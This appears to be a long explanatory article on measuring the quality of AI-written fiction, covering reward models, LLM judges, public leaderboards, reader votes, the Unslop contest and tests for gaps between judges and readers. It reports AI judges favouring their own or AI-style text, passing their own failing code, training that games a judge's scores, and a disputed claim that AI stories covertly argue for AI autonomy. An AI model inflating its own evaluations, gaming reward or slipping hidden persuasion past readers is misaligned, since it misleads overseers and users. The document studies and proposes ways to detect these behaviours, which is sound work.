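Writing out their reasoning before choosing lowered the reward models' accuracy from 78% to 72%, although larger versions reached 74%. This may be because they learned from explanations by GPT-4.1, which itself agreed with the votes only 70% of the time. Alibaba's reward model also writes an analysis before choosing, but its developers discarded example analyses that reached the wrong verdict. It predicted screenwriters' choices better than a conventional reward model did. Written reasoning may therefore help when models learn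 it from good examples.

Most features of the judges' explanations were only weakly related to whether their verdicts matched the votes. Discussion of the plot was the best predictor, and verdicts whose explanations included it were noticeably more accurate.

### From human stories to AI stories

Developers would like to use such a reward model on AI-written stories, but these results are all for stories written by people. Fein and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the score-giving reward model to select the best and worst for each prompt. They recruited 46 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific to choose between the two online, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. The participants chose the story the reward model had scored higher 56.4% of the time.

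That is a small preference given how far apart the stories' scores are. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 64 stories differ by about 4.7 standard deviations. A win rate of 56.4% then implies a correlation of only about 0.05 between the reward model's score and one reader's opinion of stories for the same prompt. Correcting for the noise ceiling, with a single-reader reliability of 0.3, raises the correlation to about 0.09.

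Chance could also explain the result. The study had about 460 judgements, but several people judged each pair. If their answers had a correlation of 0.2, the judgements would provide only as much information as about 150 independent ones, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 48% to 64%.

Fein and colleagues write that the study confirmed that their models generalise to new AI stories, but results in their appendix give reason for doubt. They tested their best reward model on five other sets of pairs, which consist largely of AI-written text and edited drafts. Its accuracy was 67% on one set and between 47% and 54% on the other four, including 54% on pairs from LM Arena, a public voting site. A model trained on one crowd's preferences may therefore be of little use for predicting another's.

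Votes on human stories are weak evidence for claims about AI stories. Reddit users' stories vary a great deal in premise, humour and basic competence, and a reward model can score well by detecting those differences. Sixty-four attempts at one prompt by two similar models probably vary much less. They may also share faults, such as a metaphor in every sentence, that were too rare on Reddit before 2023 for the reward model to learn to penalise.

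### Public leaderboards

Public leaderboards avoid this problem by collecting votes on AI text directly. The best-known site is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched it, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm. Visitors choose between two responses without knowing which models wrote them, and the site converts their choices into Elo-like ratings. It has a separate ranking for creative writing.

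In the ranking Arena (2026) published on 22 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first for creative writing with a rating of 1,525, four points ahead of the second model. The text section as a whole had 1,508,322 votes on 425 models, but that total covers all kinds of chat.

A four-point Elo lead means an expected win rate of 50.6%. Reliably detecting a preference this small would take about 59,000 independent comparisons between the two models. Anyone choosing between them for writing fiction can reasonably treat them as tied and consider the price. The site lists Gemini 3.8 Flash as nearly as good as the leaders at a tenth of the cost.

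Arena has some features of an independent panel. Its voters don't know which model wrote which text, and developers cannot choose the voters or their requests. But voters don't give reasons, and "creative writing" can include a limerick or a birthday speech as well as a short story. Outsiders also can't separate keen readers of fiction from people trying out a chatbot, so the ranking averages the tastes of whoever happened to vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* showed that companies withheld low scores even though the voting was blind.

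### Surge's objection to casual voters

Surge AI argues that Arena's voters often spend only a few seconds on a comparison and therefore reward confident prose, punchy phrasing and neat formatting. Coherence and restraint take longer to notice. A hurried voter would miss the kind of error the company describes, in which a character sits down in a diner booth but later falls out of a chair.

Surge sells human evaluation to AI companies, so it benefits if customers distrust both automated judges and unpaid voters. It gives no measurements to support its estimate that people vote after a few seconds. Two 500-word stories take about four minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so votes cast that quickly would be a serious problem if they were common.

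The closest independent evidence on how carefully Arena's visitors read comes from a different group, paid Mechanical Turk workers. Karpinska and colleagues timed these workers and found that many had barely read the stories. Arena's visitors might be more careful, because they wanted an answer to their own request, or less careful, because they aren't paid. Arena could find out by recording how long visitors take to vote after the responses finish, then checking whether its ranking changes without the fastest votes.

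Surge's alternative is Hemingway-bench, a leaderboard based on more than 5,000 blind pairwise comparisons by professional screenwriters, poets, copyeditors and other experienced writers. They also rated each response on eight qualities, including coherence and humour, and explained their choices. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro took the top places along with Claude Opus 4.5, though newer models have since superseded all three.

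The written explanations are more useful than bare votes. One prompt was for a story about leaving high school for college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. An expert counted four metaphors in the first five sentences of one response and objected that the story ended years after college instead of being about the move there. Several judges unanimously preferred the other response, written by Gemini 3 Flash.

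The automated judge for EQ-Bench, another writing leaderboard, strongly preferred the version with the metaphors. It rated Gemini's story better at avoiding wordiness and "poetic overload", but rated the other story better on seven other qualities, including coherence. As with GPT-5.4's scores for POLARIS-9B, the judge detected the fault, but this had little effect on its overall verdict.

Surge reports that EQ-Bench's judge agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". The wording suggests that 43%, which is worse than guessing, was the lowest of several results. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two of the experts agreed with each other.

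Hemingway-bench is not an independent check either. Surge recruited the writers from its own platform and chose them partly for their high scores at evaluating writing there. If those scores depend on agreement with other reviewers, the panel will have unusually uniform tastes. The prompts include business documents and emails to landlords, so a model can rank high without writing good fiction. The sample is also modest. With at least ten models, there are at least 45 possible pairings. That leaves at most about 110 comparisons per pairing, with a margin of error of at least nine percentage points.

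The dispute would be easier to settle if Surge's experts and Arena's visitors judged the same pairs of stories. Even then, disagreement between the two groups would not prove that the visitors had been careless, because trained writers and lay readers can have different tastes.

### Mark Lawrence's vote

In August 2025, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence asked readers of his blog to judge eight very short stories about a demon. Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron each wrote one, and ChatGPT wrote the other four. AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* identifies the model as ChatGPT 5. Readers guessed whether each story was by a person or an AI and rated it out of five stars.

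In *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, Lawrence (2025) reports that voters identified three stories correctly, got three wrong and were almost evenly split on two. The AI stories had a higher average rating, and one of them was the overall favourite. In a similar test two years earlier, the human authors had done better on the whole. Lawrence, who hates the idea of AI-written fiction, calls the result a "huge shock" but warns that the test was not scientifically rigorous.

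The number of votes fell fairly steadily, from about 3,000 guesses about the origin of the first story to 1,129 ratings of the eighth. Some of that drop may come from people who guessed a story's origin but did not rate it. The rest could affect the result, because the people who stayed may have been more generous or fonder of short fiction.

Suppose, for example, that all eight stories are equally good, but half the readers give every story 2.5 stars and the other half give every story 3.5. If the harsh readers leave after the second story, the first two stories average 3.0 and the other six average 3.5. The human stories were the first, second, sixth and eighth, so they would average 3.25, while the AI stories would average 3.5 despite being no better. Real readers won't have left in such a simple pattern, but Lawrence could check for this effect by counting only people who rated all eight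 stories. Shuffling the order for each reader would have prevented most of it.

Readers' guesses about a story's origin may also have influenced their ratings, since people tend to mark down stories they believe are by AI. A large majority thought Wurts's story was AI-written, which may have lowered its rating. Even with a thousand votes on every story, the comparison includes only four stories by people and four by one model.

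### Did the format favour the model?

Thing of Things' *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing fiction* argues that the vote mostly showed how badly the novelists wrote flash fiction. These stories of a few hundred words require different skills from long fantasy series. The blogger thought only one of the eight stories was competently written, and it was by a person.

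Lawrence agrees about the format and chose it deliberately. The four authors mainly write long books, and AI does best on very short pieces. Lawrence expected the human authors to win completely with 20,000-word novellas, which would have revealed little about how far AI had come. With very short pieces, the two sides were close enough for an interesting contest. This is a good reason for the design, but it means the result should not be generalised to novels, or even to short stories of ordinary length.

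A fairer test of very short fiction would use writers who practise it. One of Lawrence's readers suggested writers from r/WritingPrompts, who would be less famous than Hobb but more experienced at writing a complete story from someone else's idea.

The Thing of Things blogger also doubts that anyone who liked the voters' favourite story read it attentively. In it, a demon in a suit "the colour of overripe plums" licks the condensation at a bus stop, as if tasting the air for secrets. The blogger's friends could not agree on whether the demon was licking the glass or the fog.

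This is persuasive criticism but weak evidence about the voters. A person can notice that an image is muddled and still enjoy the mood. One commenter on Lawrence's blog liked the story's atmosphere enough to ask for the prompt. Some voters probably did skim, but the ratings alone don't distinguish them from readers who don't mind a confused simile.

A commenter on Thing of Things offers another explanation. Someone who gives up after two mediocre stories never votes on the rest, so the most demanding readers may be missing from the results. A paid panel has less of this problem because its members have a reason to finish.

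### The Unslop contest

In 2026, the company Hyperstition AI held a contest for fiction written entirely by AI. It had previously released 5,000 AI-generated novels, which retell old plots such as *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion, according to Aaron, in *Silicon Morality Plays*. The new contest, called Unslop, was supposed to produce something better. ("Slop" is a common insult for careless AI writing.)

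Applicants had to explain what was wrong with AI fiction and how they would fix it. Horst answered in *Machining Friction* that the parts of AI fiction are interchangeable, so a reader could replace almost any sentence or character without damaging the story. The organisers eliminated a hundred applicants in the first round and more in the second, then gave the semifinalists a subscription to a model and a deadline of 30 April to submit a story.

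The Unslop AI fiction contest accepted stories of 500 to 10,000 words, with no human-written prose and no editing after the model had finished. Entrants also had to submit their harness, meaning the prompts and software that took the model through planning, drafting and revising. Six finalists' stories, dated 6 June, are in the *'Unslop AI fiction contest' directory* on the writer Gwern Branwen's website. The winner, "The June", is about a man who can turn experiences into food. He leaves his wife in order to cook the experience, because the worst ones taste best.

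Entrants could not edit the model's prose, but they could choose among its outputs. On the forum The Motte, a finalist who won $500 describes reading hundreds of thousands of tokens of AI prose and revising the harness dozens of times. They also gave the model a large sample of their own writing to learn from. The contest therefore tested the best writing a determined person could get from a model, which is probably much better than what the model writes for an ordinary user.

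Reactions to the contest entries were mixed. The Common Reader's critic, who had only begun to read them, wrote in *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* that they were "not slop" but "also not especially good". Branwen thought the best were worth reading and might be worth rereading after careful editing. A commenter on The Motte complained of purple prose and quoted a passage that used three metaphors to say that something had no taste.

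The critic reports that ChatGPT rated the work very highly. This fits the bias towards AI prose that other studies have found, but it is only an anecdote. The rating means little unless we know the prompt and whether ChatGPT would have rated an ordinary story as highly. The critic and the commenters knew they were reading AI fiction, and that knowledge tends to lower people's ratings. A better comparison would mix the finalists with published human stories and hide the authors' names from both people and ChatGPT.

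### The dispute over hidden allegories

A commenter in networked's Hacker News thread, *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, quotes Branwen's argument that a large fraction of the contest's stories work as allegories of being a chatbot. They typically dwell on the powerlessness of AIs and the moral importance of giving them more autonomy. Most of the judges did not notice the allegories while reading the semifinalists. Branwen calls the pattern "AI allegory steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

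One of Branwen's examples is "The Tallyman", a horror story about a supernatural debt collector. A commenter who had just read it could find neither the allegory nor its moral, thought the obsession was more likely the reader's, and joked that Senator McCarthy would have found communism in half the same stories. Another commenter agreed that the Tallyman resembled an AI but saw no argument for freeing it.

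Branwen replied with details from the text. The creature has a clerk's voice that has said "may I help you" ten thousand times. It must obey its rules, and a character exploits them much as a user might try to trick a chatbot. Monsters in this kind of horror normally feel no regret, but this one seems to regret what it has to do, telling its victim, "I cannot take less than I am owed." Branwen therefore reads the story as a tragedy about a being that cannot act on its conscience, and thinks the reader should conclude that such beings need good values and more freedom. Branwen conceded that an easier example might have been better.

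The comparison to a chatbot seems fair, but the political moral is much less certain. Genies, golems and demons bound to the letter of a bargain are far older than AI, and a human author could give one a moment of regret to make it more interesting. Branwen noticed the pattern after reading many entries, which is a good way to find a theme but also makes it easier to see that theme everywhere.

Some of the allegories about AI may have come from the entrants' own material. Horst planned to build a harness around theory and research about AI, along with Horst's own essays on the subject. A model given that material could easily write about machines even if it had no tendency to do so otherwise. Since every entrant submitted a harness, a researcher could check whether the allegories also appear in stories whose prompts never mention AI.

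A blinded panel could test the rest of Branwen's claim. Panelists would read contest entries mixed with human-written stories about creatures bound by rules, and say what each story was about without knowing who wrote it or the study's purpose. If they mentioned AI or unjust servitude much more often for the AI-written stories, that would strongly support the claim. If they rarely did, a careful reader might still find an allegory, so several critics should also look for one without knowing who wrote the stories. Testing whether such stories change readers' opinions of AI would require a separate experiment.

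Readers in an ordinary study see only a story or two each, so they would probably miss a political theme that recurs across stories, and they could also miss the ominous tone that Damani and colleagues found.

### Juries and crowds

The Unslop judges were a jury, and Lawrence's voters were a crowd. A jury is a small group, usually chosen for expertise, whose members read all or most of the entries and may discuss them before agreeing on a winner. A crowd is large and mostly anonymous, and its members may read only a few entries. Reporting "the judges preferred Story A" and "readers preferred Story A" as the same kind of evidence hides this difference.

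A crowd's size is an advantage only if its members' mistakes are mostly unrelated. Suppose most people would prefer Story A after a careful reading, and hurried voters choose it 52% of the time. The probability that a majority of 1,001 independent voters will favour Story A is about 90%. If a flashier opening in Story B lowers each voter's chance of choosing Story A to 48%, that probability falls to about 10%, and adding more voters lowers it further. Five independent jurors who read carefully and each choose Story A 65% of the time, regardless of Story B's opening, would favour Story A by majority about 76% of the time.

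When jurors discuss a story, one who spots a contradiction can point it out to the others, but a persuasive juror can also lead the others to adopt a personal taste. Five votes cast after a discussion may therefore provide little more information than one. Scores are more useful for checking an automated judge if jurors record them before they talk.

Jurors can also all lack the same skill, such as recognizing AI prose. Three of the five stories chosen by the judges of the 2026 Commonwealth Prize look AI-written, according to The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster*. The detector Pangram flagged them, and the article's author noticed that their metaphors had no connection to what followed. Neither observation proves who wrote the stories. The author suspects that the judges had not read much AI prose. If so, a jury for AI fiction needs at least one member who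 has.

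## Testing the explanations for a gap

Suppose a developer trains model A on scores from an automated judge in the same model family, then compares A with model B from another company. Across 200 pairs of stories, the judge prefers A's story 70% of the time and a panel of lay readers prefers it 50% of the time. The gap may come from the readers, the judge, the wording of the questions or the training, and each explanation predicts a different result from further tests.

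The easiest first test is to compare the judge's and readers' choices pair by pair. With these win rates, they could have picked the same story in anywhere from 20% to 80% of pairs. At 80%, the judge would have chosen A in every pair where the readers did, and in 40% of the pairs where they chose B. Such a judge identifies many of the stories readers like but is biased towards A. It might still rank A's stories against each other well, because the bias would apply to all of them. At 50%, its choices would be unrelated to the readers', and it would be useless for ranking A's stories too.

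### Adding readers

Noise in readers' judgments can hide a real preference. Suppose readers would, after careful thought, prefer A's story in 70% of pairs, but the stories are so close that after a single reading they pick the better one only 55% of the time. The win rate would then be 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45, or 52%, which a panel of this size cannot distinguish from 50%.

If noise explains the gap, adding readers to each pair and counting majority votes will move the win rate towards the judge's. In this example, it would reach about 57% with 21 readers per pair and 64% with 101. If it stays at 50% no matter how many readers the developer adds, noise is not the explanation. The developer also needs more than 200 pairs, because with 200 the margin of error is about seven points either way.

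### Comparing one quality at a time

The judge and the readers may have answered different questions. If the judge's prompt stresses vivid detail and the readers said which story they enjoyed more, both results could be accurate. The gap should then be large for some qualities and small for others. A direct test is to give the judge's question to a new group of readers and the readers' question to the judge. If the judge originally chose A 70% of the time and the readers chose it 50% of the time, and these rates switch when the questions do, the wording caused the gap.

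People can mean different things by the same word. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers compared AI stories with human ones and said which was kitschier and which they enjoyed more. Among those who understood kitsch as bad art, 29% enjoyed the AI story more if they had called it the kitschier one, compared with 91% if they had called the human story kitschier. Among those who associated kitsch with fluency, the figures were 80% and 52%, so for them calling a story kitsch went with liking it. Readers may differ as much over "creative", so asking something concrete, such as whether the ending surprised them, is safer.

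A judge's comments on separate qualities can also be unreliable. Haverals and Martin's 2026 revision of their paper on Queneau, now called *The human-authorship halo*, compared 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, one model discussed the same two texts, once with true authorship labels and once with the labels reversed. Arguments about how well the texts followed formal rules switched to favour the other text in 30% of cases, while arguments about clarity switched in only 9%. Language models also coded these explanations, so the percentages are approximate, but a judge's remarks about clarity may deserve more trust than its remarks about form.

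### Judges that favour their own text

Self-preference is an obvious possible explanation for the gap when the judge and model A come from the same family. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested three models on news summaries. All three could pick out their own summaries more often than chance. When they trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, self-preference rose and fell roughly in step. This suggested that a judge might favour a text because the judge had written it.

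A strong model might also prefer its own text because that text is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this explanation on mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check the answers. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model's own answer was seldom the wrong one.

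Even the 86% may not be favouritism, since a judge that could not solve a problem may be unable to tell which solution is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. Whenever a judge had written the worse of two answers, they replaced its answer with a similarly bad one by another model and asked again. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference:

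self-preference = probability of choosing its own worse answer − probability of choosing another model's worse answer

Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. When the researchers repeated the news-summary experiment, they found no remaining self-preference. GPT-4 gave its own worse summaries an average 49% probability of being chosen, compared with 67% for other models' worse summaries.

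The 90% figure is an average that includes judges like GPT-4, whose negative results offset other judges' positive ones. Some self-preference clearly remained after the control was applied. For Gemma 2 9B, for example, it fell from 43.5 to 22.9 percentage points on one set of general questions. GPT-5 also decided which news summaries were worse, so the experiment could miss any bias that GPT-5 shared with the judges.

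A detailed rubric does not remove the problem either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models mark one another's work against yes-or-no criteria. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code on 38% of the tests that the code had failed, compared with about 2% for code by models from other companies. GPT-5 makes fewer mistakes, and they may be harder to spot, but on tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still about five times as lenient towards its own code as towards Claude's.

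Some of this leniency may arise because the misunderstanding that led a model to write a bug also stops it from noticing the bug. Similarly, a model that ends every paragraph of its fiction with an aphorism presumably does so because its training favoured aphorisms, and it may then give them high scores as a judge.

Pombal and colleagues found that pairwise comparison produced much more self-preference than rubric scoring. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Some models judged their own answers more strictly than those of other models. On medical conversations, for example, Llama 4 Maverick was about 30% less likely to overlook a fault in its own answers than in other models'.

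### A shared taste for AI prose

Several judges may prefer AI text in general without favouring their own. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed language models two descriptions of the same item, such as a product, one written by a person and one by a model, and had them choose between the two. Because both descriptions were of the same item, the models could not simply be choosing the better product. They chose the AI-described option more often than people did.

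Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the study's data to separate a general preference for AI text from a preference for one's own. Five models had written the descriptions, and the same five had judged them. Żatuchin fitted this equation to each share of comparisons won by the AI text:

share = overall average + writer's effect + judge's effect + own-model premium

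The writer's effect is high if every judge tends to choose that model's text, and the judge's effect is high if that judge tends to choose AI text in general. The last term, which applies only when a model judges its own writing, came to 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The models' shared preference was much larger. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

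These models date from 2023 and 2024, and Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. The human comparison in the 2024 version of *AI-AI Bias* is also limited, because research assistants rather than shoppers made the choices. They preferred the human product descriptions, but for summaries of scientific papers they chose GPT-4's 167 times and the human ones 88 times. The models' preference for AI summaries may therefore be partly explained by the summaries' quality.

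Story research also suggests that family effects are often modest. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared each judge's preference for its own family's feedback with the other judges' preference for it. Gemma's preference was 3.8 points higher than the other judges' and Llama's was 2.6 points higher, while Qwen's was 2.8 points lower. *PREFINE* (2025), a study of personalised stories, checked a Llama-based judge against a Gemma-based one and found little sign of family bias.

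To test model A's 70% win rate, the developer should have judges from several other model families compare the same pairs. If they choose A 52% of the time on average, the original judge's preference for its own family could explain the 18-point difference. If they choose A 69% of the time, self-preference explains almost nothing.

That second result would still allow for the possibility that the judges share a taste for AI prose. Because A and B are both AI models, this taste could explain the gap only if A's prose is more typical of AI than B's. The developer can test this by adding human stories written from the same outlines. If the judges pick A's stories over the human ones much more often than they pick B's, while readers pick A's and B's about equally often, the judges probably like something about AI prose that A has more of.

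The developer might reply that A's stories are better and the readers missed it. People can check some of the judge's reasons against the text, such as a claim that a character in B's story leaves a coat on the ferry and is later wearing it. New readers could then compare the stories with the confirmed errors marked. If they favour A more than the first panel did, the judge had detected real flaws that the first panel overlooked.

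### Text that the judge finds predictable

Automated judges may favour AI prose because they can predict it easily. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' verdicts with people's votes on chatbot conversations. Most of the models favoured responses with low perplexity, meaning text they could easily predict, and several did so more strongly than people did. For most of the models, it made little difference whether they had written the response themselves. Since a model can usually predict its own text easily, self-preference could be a side effect of a general preference for predictable text.

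The same paper's evidence that GPT-4 favours its own responses is less convincing. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. However, people preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of these pairs, so a fair judge that could recognise the model's general quality would also tend to choose its response when unsure.

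Tutone and colleagues found a similar pattern in short stories. The more predictable a story was to their Llama judge, the higher the judge tended to score it on all 11 qualities. The relationship was stronger for originality and novelty than for surprise, which is odd, because original writing should be harder to predict. But the judge's preference for AI stories could have produced this pattern by itself, since AI prose is usually more predictable than human prose.

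Predictability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Pombal and colleagues report that, among the quarter of outputs each judge found most predictable, judges were still about 1.5 times as likely to overlook failures in their own code as in other models' code, although the uncertainty was large. Recognition was a better predictor of leniency. Judges were lenient towards code they identified as their own and slightly harsh towards their own code when they did not recognise it.

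The developer could calculate the perplexity of each story from models A and B and look only at pairs with similar values. If the judge's preference for A disappears in those pairs, predictability is a plausible cause. Many commercial models do not provide the probabilities needed for this calculation, but the developer could use an openly available model from the same family instead.

### Editing length and style

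If A's stories are longer or more ornate than B's, either feature could explain the judge's preference. Length explained the preference of the reward model that Fein and colleagues trained on uncorrected data. Laurito and colleagues had to set a word limit because their models' summaries were otherwise two or three times as long as the human ones.

To test each explanation, an editor should change one feature of a story and keep the rest the same. Comparing long stories with short ones wouldn't isolate the effect of length, because a longer story may also have a better plot. One version of each A story could be a third shorter, with the same events and dialogue, and another could be the same length with half the metaphors. The judge would then compare each version with the same B story. If halving the metaphors lowers its preference for A from 70% to 55%, ornament accounts for most of the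 gap. Adding metaphors to B's stories should then also lower the preference for A.

Any rewriting may change a story in unintended ways, so the test also needs a version in which the editor rephrases sentences without changing the story's length or ornament. Human editors are preferable to a language model, which may introduce phrases that the automated judge likes. Human readers should compare the versions too. If they also like story A less without its metaphors, the metaphors made it at least somewhat better.

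Rewriting has already helped measure self-preference in other kinds of text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference as the difference between a judge's scores for its own answers and outside "gold" judgements of the same answers. According to Żatuchin, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Style therefore seems to matter a great deal, but some of the preference remained after the styles were matched.

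### Rating checkpoints and recruiting other readers

If over-optimisation explains the gap, the gap should grow during training. Suppose the judge prefers model A's stories to model B's 52% of the time at the start of training, 61% halfway through and 70% at the end, while readers prefer A's stories 50%, 57% and 50% of the time. Training improved the stories in the first half but raised only the judge's scores in the second. If the judge instead had a fixed bias towards models in A's family, most of the 20-point gap would have been there from the start.

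These explanations can overlap. Training on a judge's scores may make A's prose more predictable to that judge, more ornate, or both. An editing test would identify the feature responsible, and the checkpoints would show when it became a problem.

The remaining possibility is that another panel would have preferred A. The 50% could average two groups with different tastes, like the profiles in *The Reader is the Metric*, for example if one chose A 70% of the time and the other 30%. Unlike the arts-faculty readers of long fiction, readers in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* preferred the AI story 67% of the time, but the two groups had read different stories. If taste was responsible, a second readership given the same 200 pairs would choose A at a different rate.

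### A parallel from literature reviews

Literature reviews summarise the research on a topic, so they are very different from stories, but they provide an unusually clear example of a gap. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, recruited 105 people who had written AI research papers and matched them to topics they knew. They compared unlabelled drafts by people and AI systems, producing about 3,000 expert judgements. Qwen3 235B, a large language model, then judged 500 of the comparisons. These are some of the resulting Elo ratings for overall usefulness:

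| Writer | Experts | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 1669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 | 2490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1286 | 2096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1136 | 1068 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The experts' ratings imply that a human draft would beat a GPT-5.2 draft about 78% of the time, while the judge's ratings imply that the human draft would almost never win.

Different priorities cannot explain this gap, because the judge and the experts also disagreed on individual criteria. The experts put the human drafts first on coverage of the literature, support for claims, structure and research suggestions, while the judge put them far below GPT-5.2's on all four. Self-preference does not fully explain the gap either, since the judge was a Qwen model and its favourite was by OpenAI. A preference for AI prose that is shared across models fits the results better.

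The judge was much better at ranking the AI systems. Across the nine systems, its published ratings and the experts' have a rank correlation of 0.97. Including the human drafts lowers the correlation to 0.64, and Zhao and colleagues report 0.47. A judge can therefore be badly wrong about human writing and still rank AI systems sensibly, at least when they differ as much as these did. On individual comparisons, the judge matched the experts only about 61% of the time.

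Two automated judges, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with each other 75% of the time on overall usefulness. Their agreement is poor evidence that either was right, because the experts agreed with one another 86% of the time and often disagreed with Qwen3. On research suggestions, the judges agreed with each other 74% of the time and the experts only 56%, so the experts' verdicts are weak evidence that the judges were wrong.

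Showing the judge similar drafts with the experts' verdicts raised its correlation with the experts on overall usefulness from 0.47 to 0.79. A developer of fiction models could try the same method with readers' choices.

### When the judge and the readers agree

If the readers also preferred A 70% of the time, the developer would probably stop investigating, but the judge and the readers might share a bias. If the judge's scores and the readers' ratings each correlate at 0.5 with length and have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.25 with each other. That could easily be mistaken for modest agreement about quality, so the editing test is worth running even when there is no gap.

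Agreement on an overall preference can also hide disagreements about particular qualities. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, for example, compared GPT-4o with human readers only on overall preference, not on creativity, coherence or engagement. GPT-4o and the readers might have based their preferences on different qualities, in which case a change that made GPT-4o more likely to pick a story could make readers like it less.

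When a model borrows a passage from a novel, a reader who hasn't read the novel will credit the passage to the model, and an automated judge may do the same. Searching for long matches with existing text, as in the Creativity Index, is a better way to detect borrowing. Human readers and automated judges may also miss covert themes, such as the disputed chatbot allegories in the Unslop contest.

A preference for A's stories is also no evidence that A is honest or safe, so those qualities need separate tests. A model can write a persuasive liar whether or not it lies to its users, and a moving story about a doctor whether or not it gives safe medical advice.

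The table summarises what a developer could reasonably conclude from different results.

| Result | Reasonable inference | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' majority votes move towards A as more readers join | Readers lean towards A, but many pairs are close | A is as far ahead as the judge's 70% suggests |
| The gap closes when both answer the same question | The original questions measured different qualities | The judge's question captures what readers enjoy |
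| Only judges from A's family prefer A | Family bias is likely | The judge recognised A's text |
| Judges from all families prefer A, but readers do not | The judges share a taste, or the readers missed something | The judges are right because they agree |
| Removing ornament from A's stories lowers the judge's preference but not the readers' | Ornament drove part of the judge's preference | Ornate prose is always worse |
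| The judge's preference for A rises across checkpoints while the readers' falls | Training went too far for these readers | The best checkpoint writes good stories |
| A second readership prefers A | The result depends on the audience | The first panel was careless |
| The judge and the readers both prefer A | Readers like these tend to prefer A's stories | A's stories are original and free of covert themes, A is honest and safe, or the agreement will survive more training |
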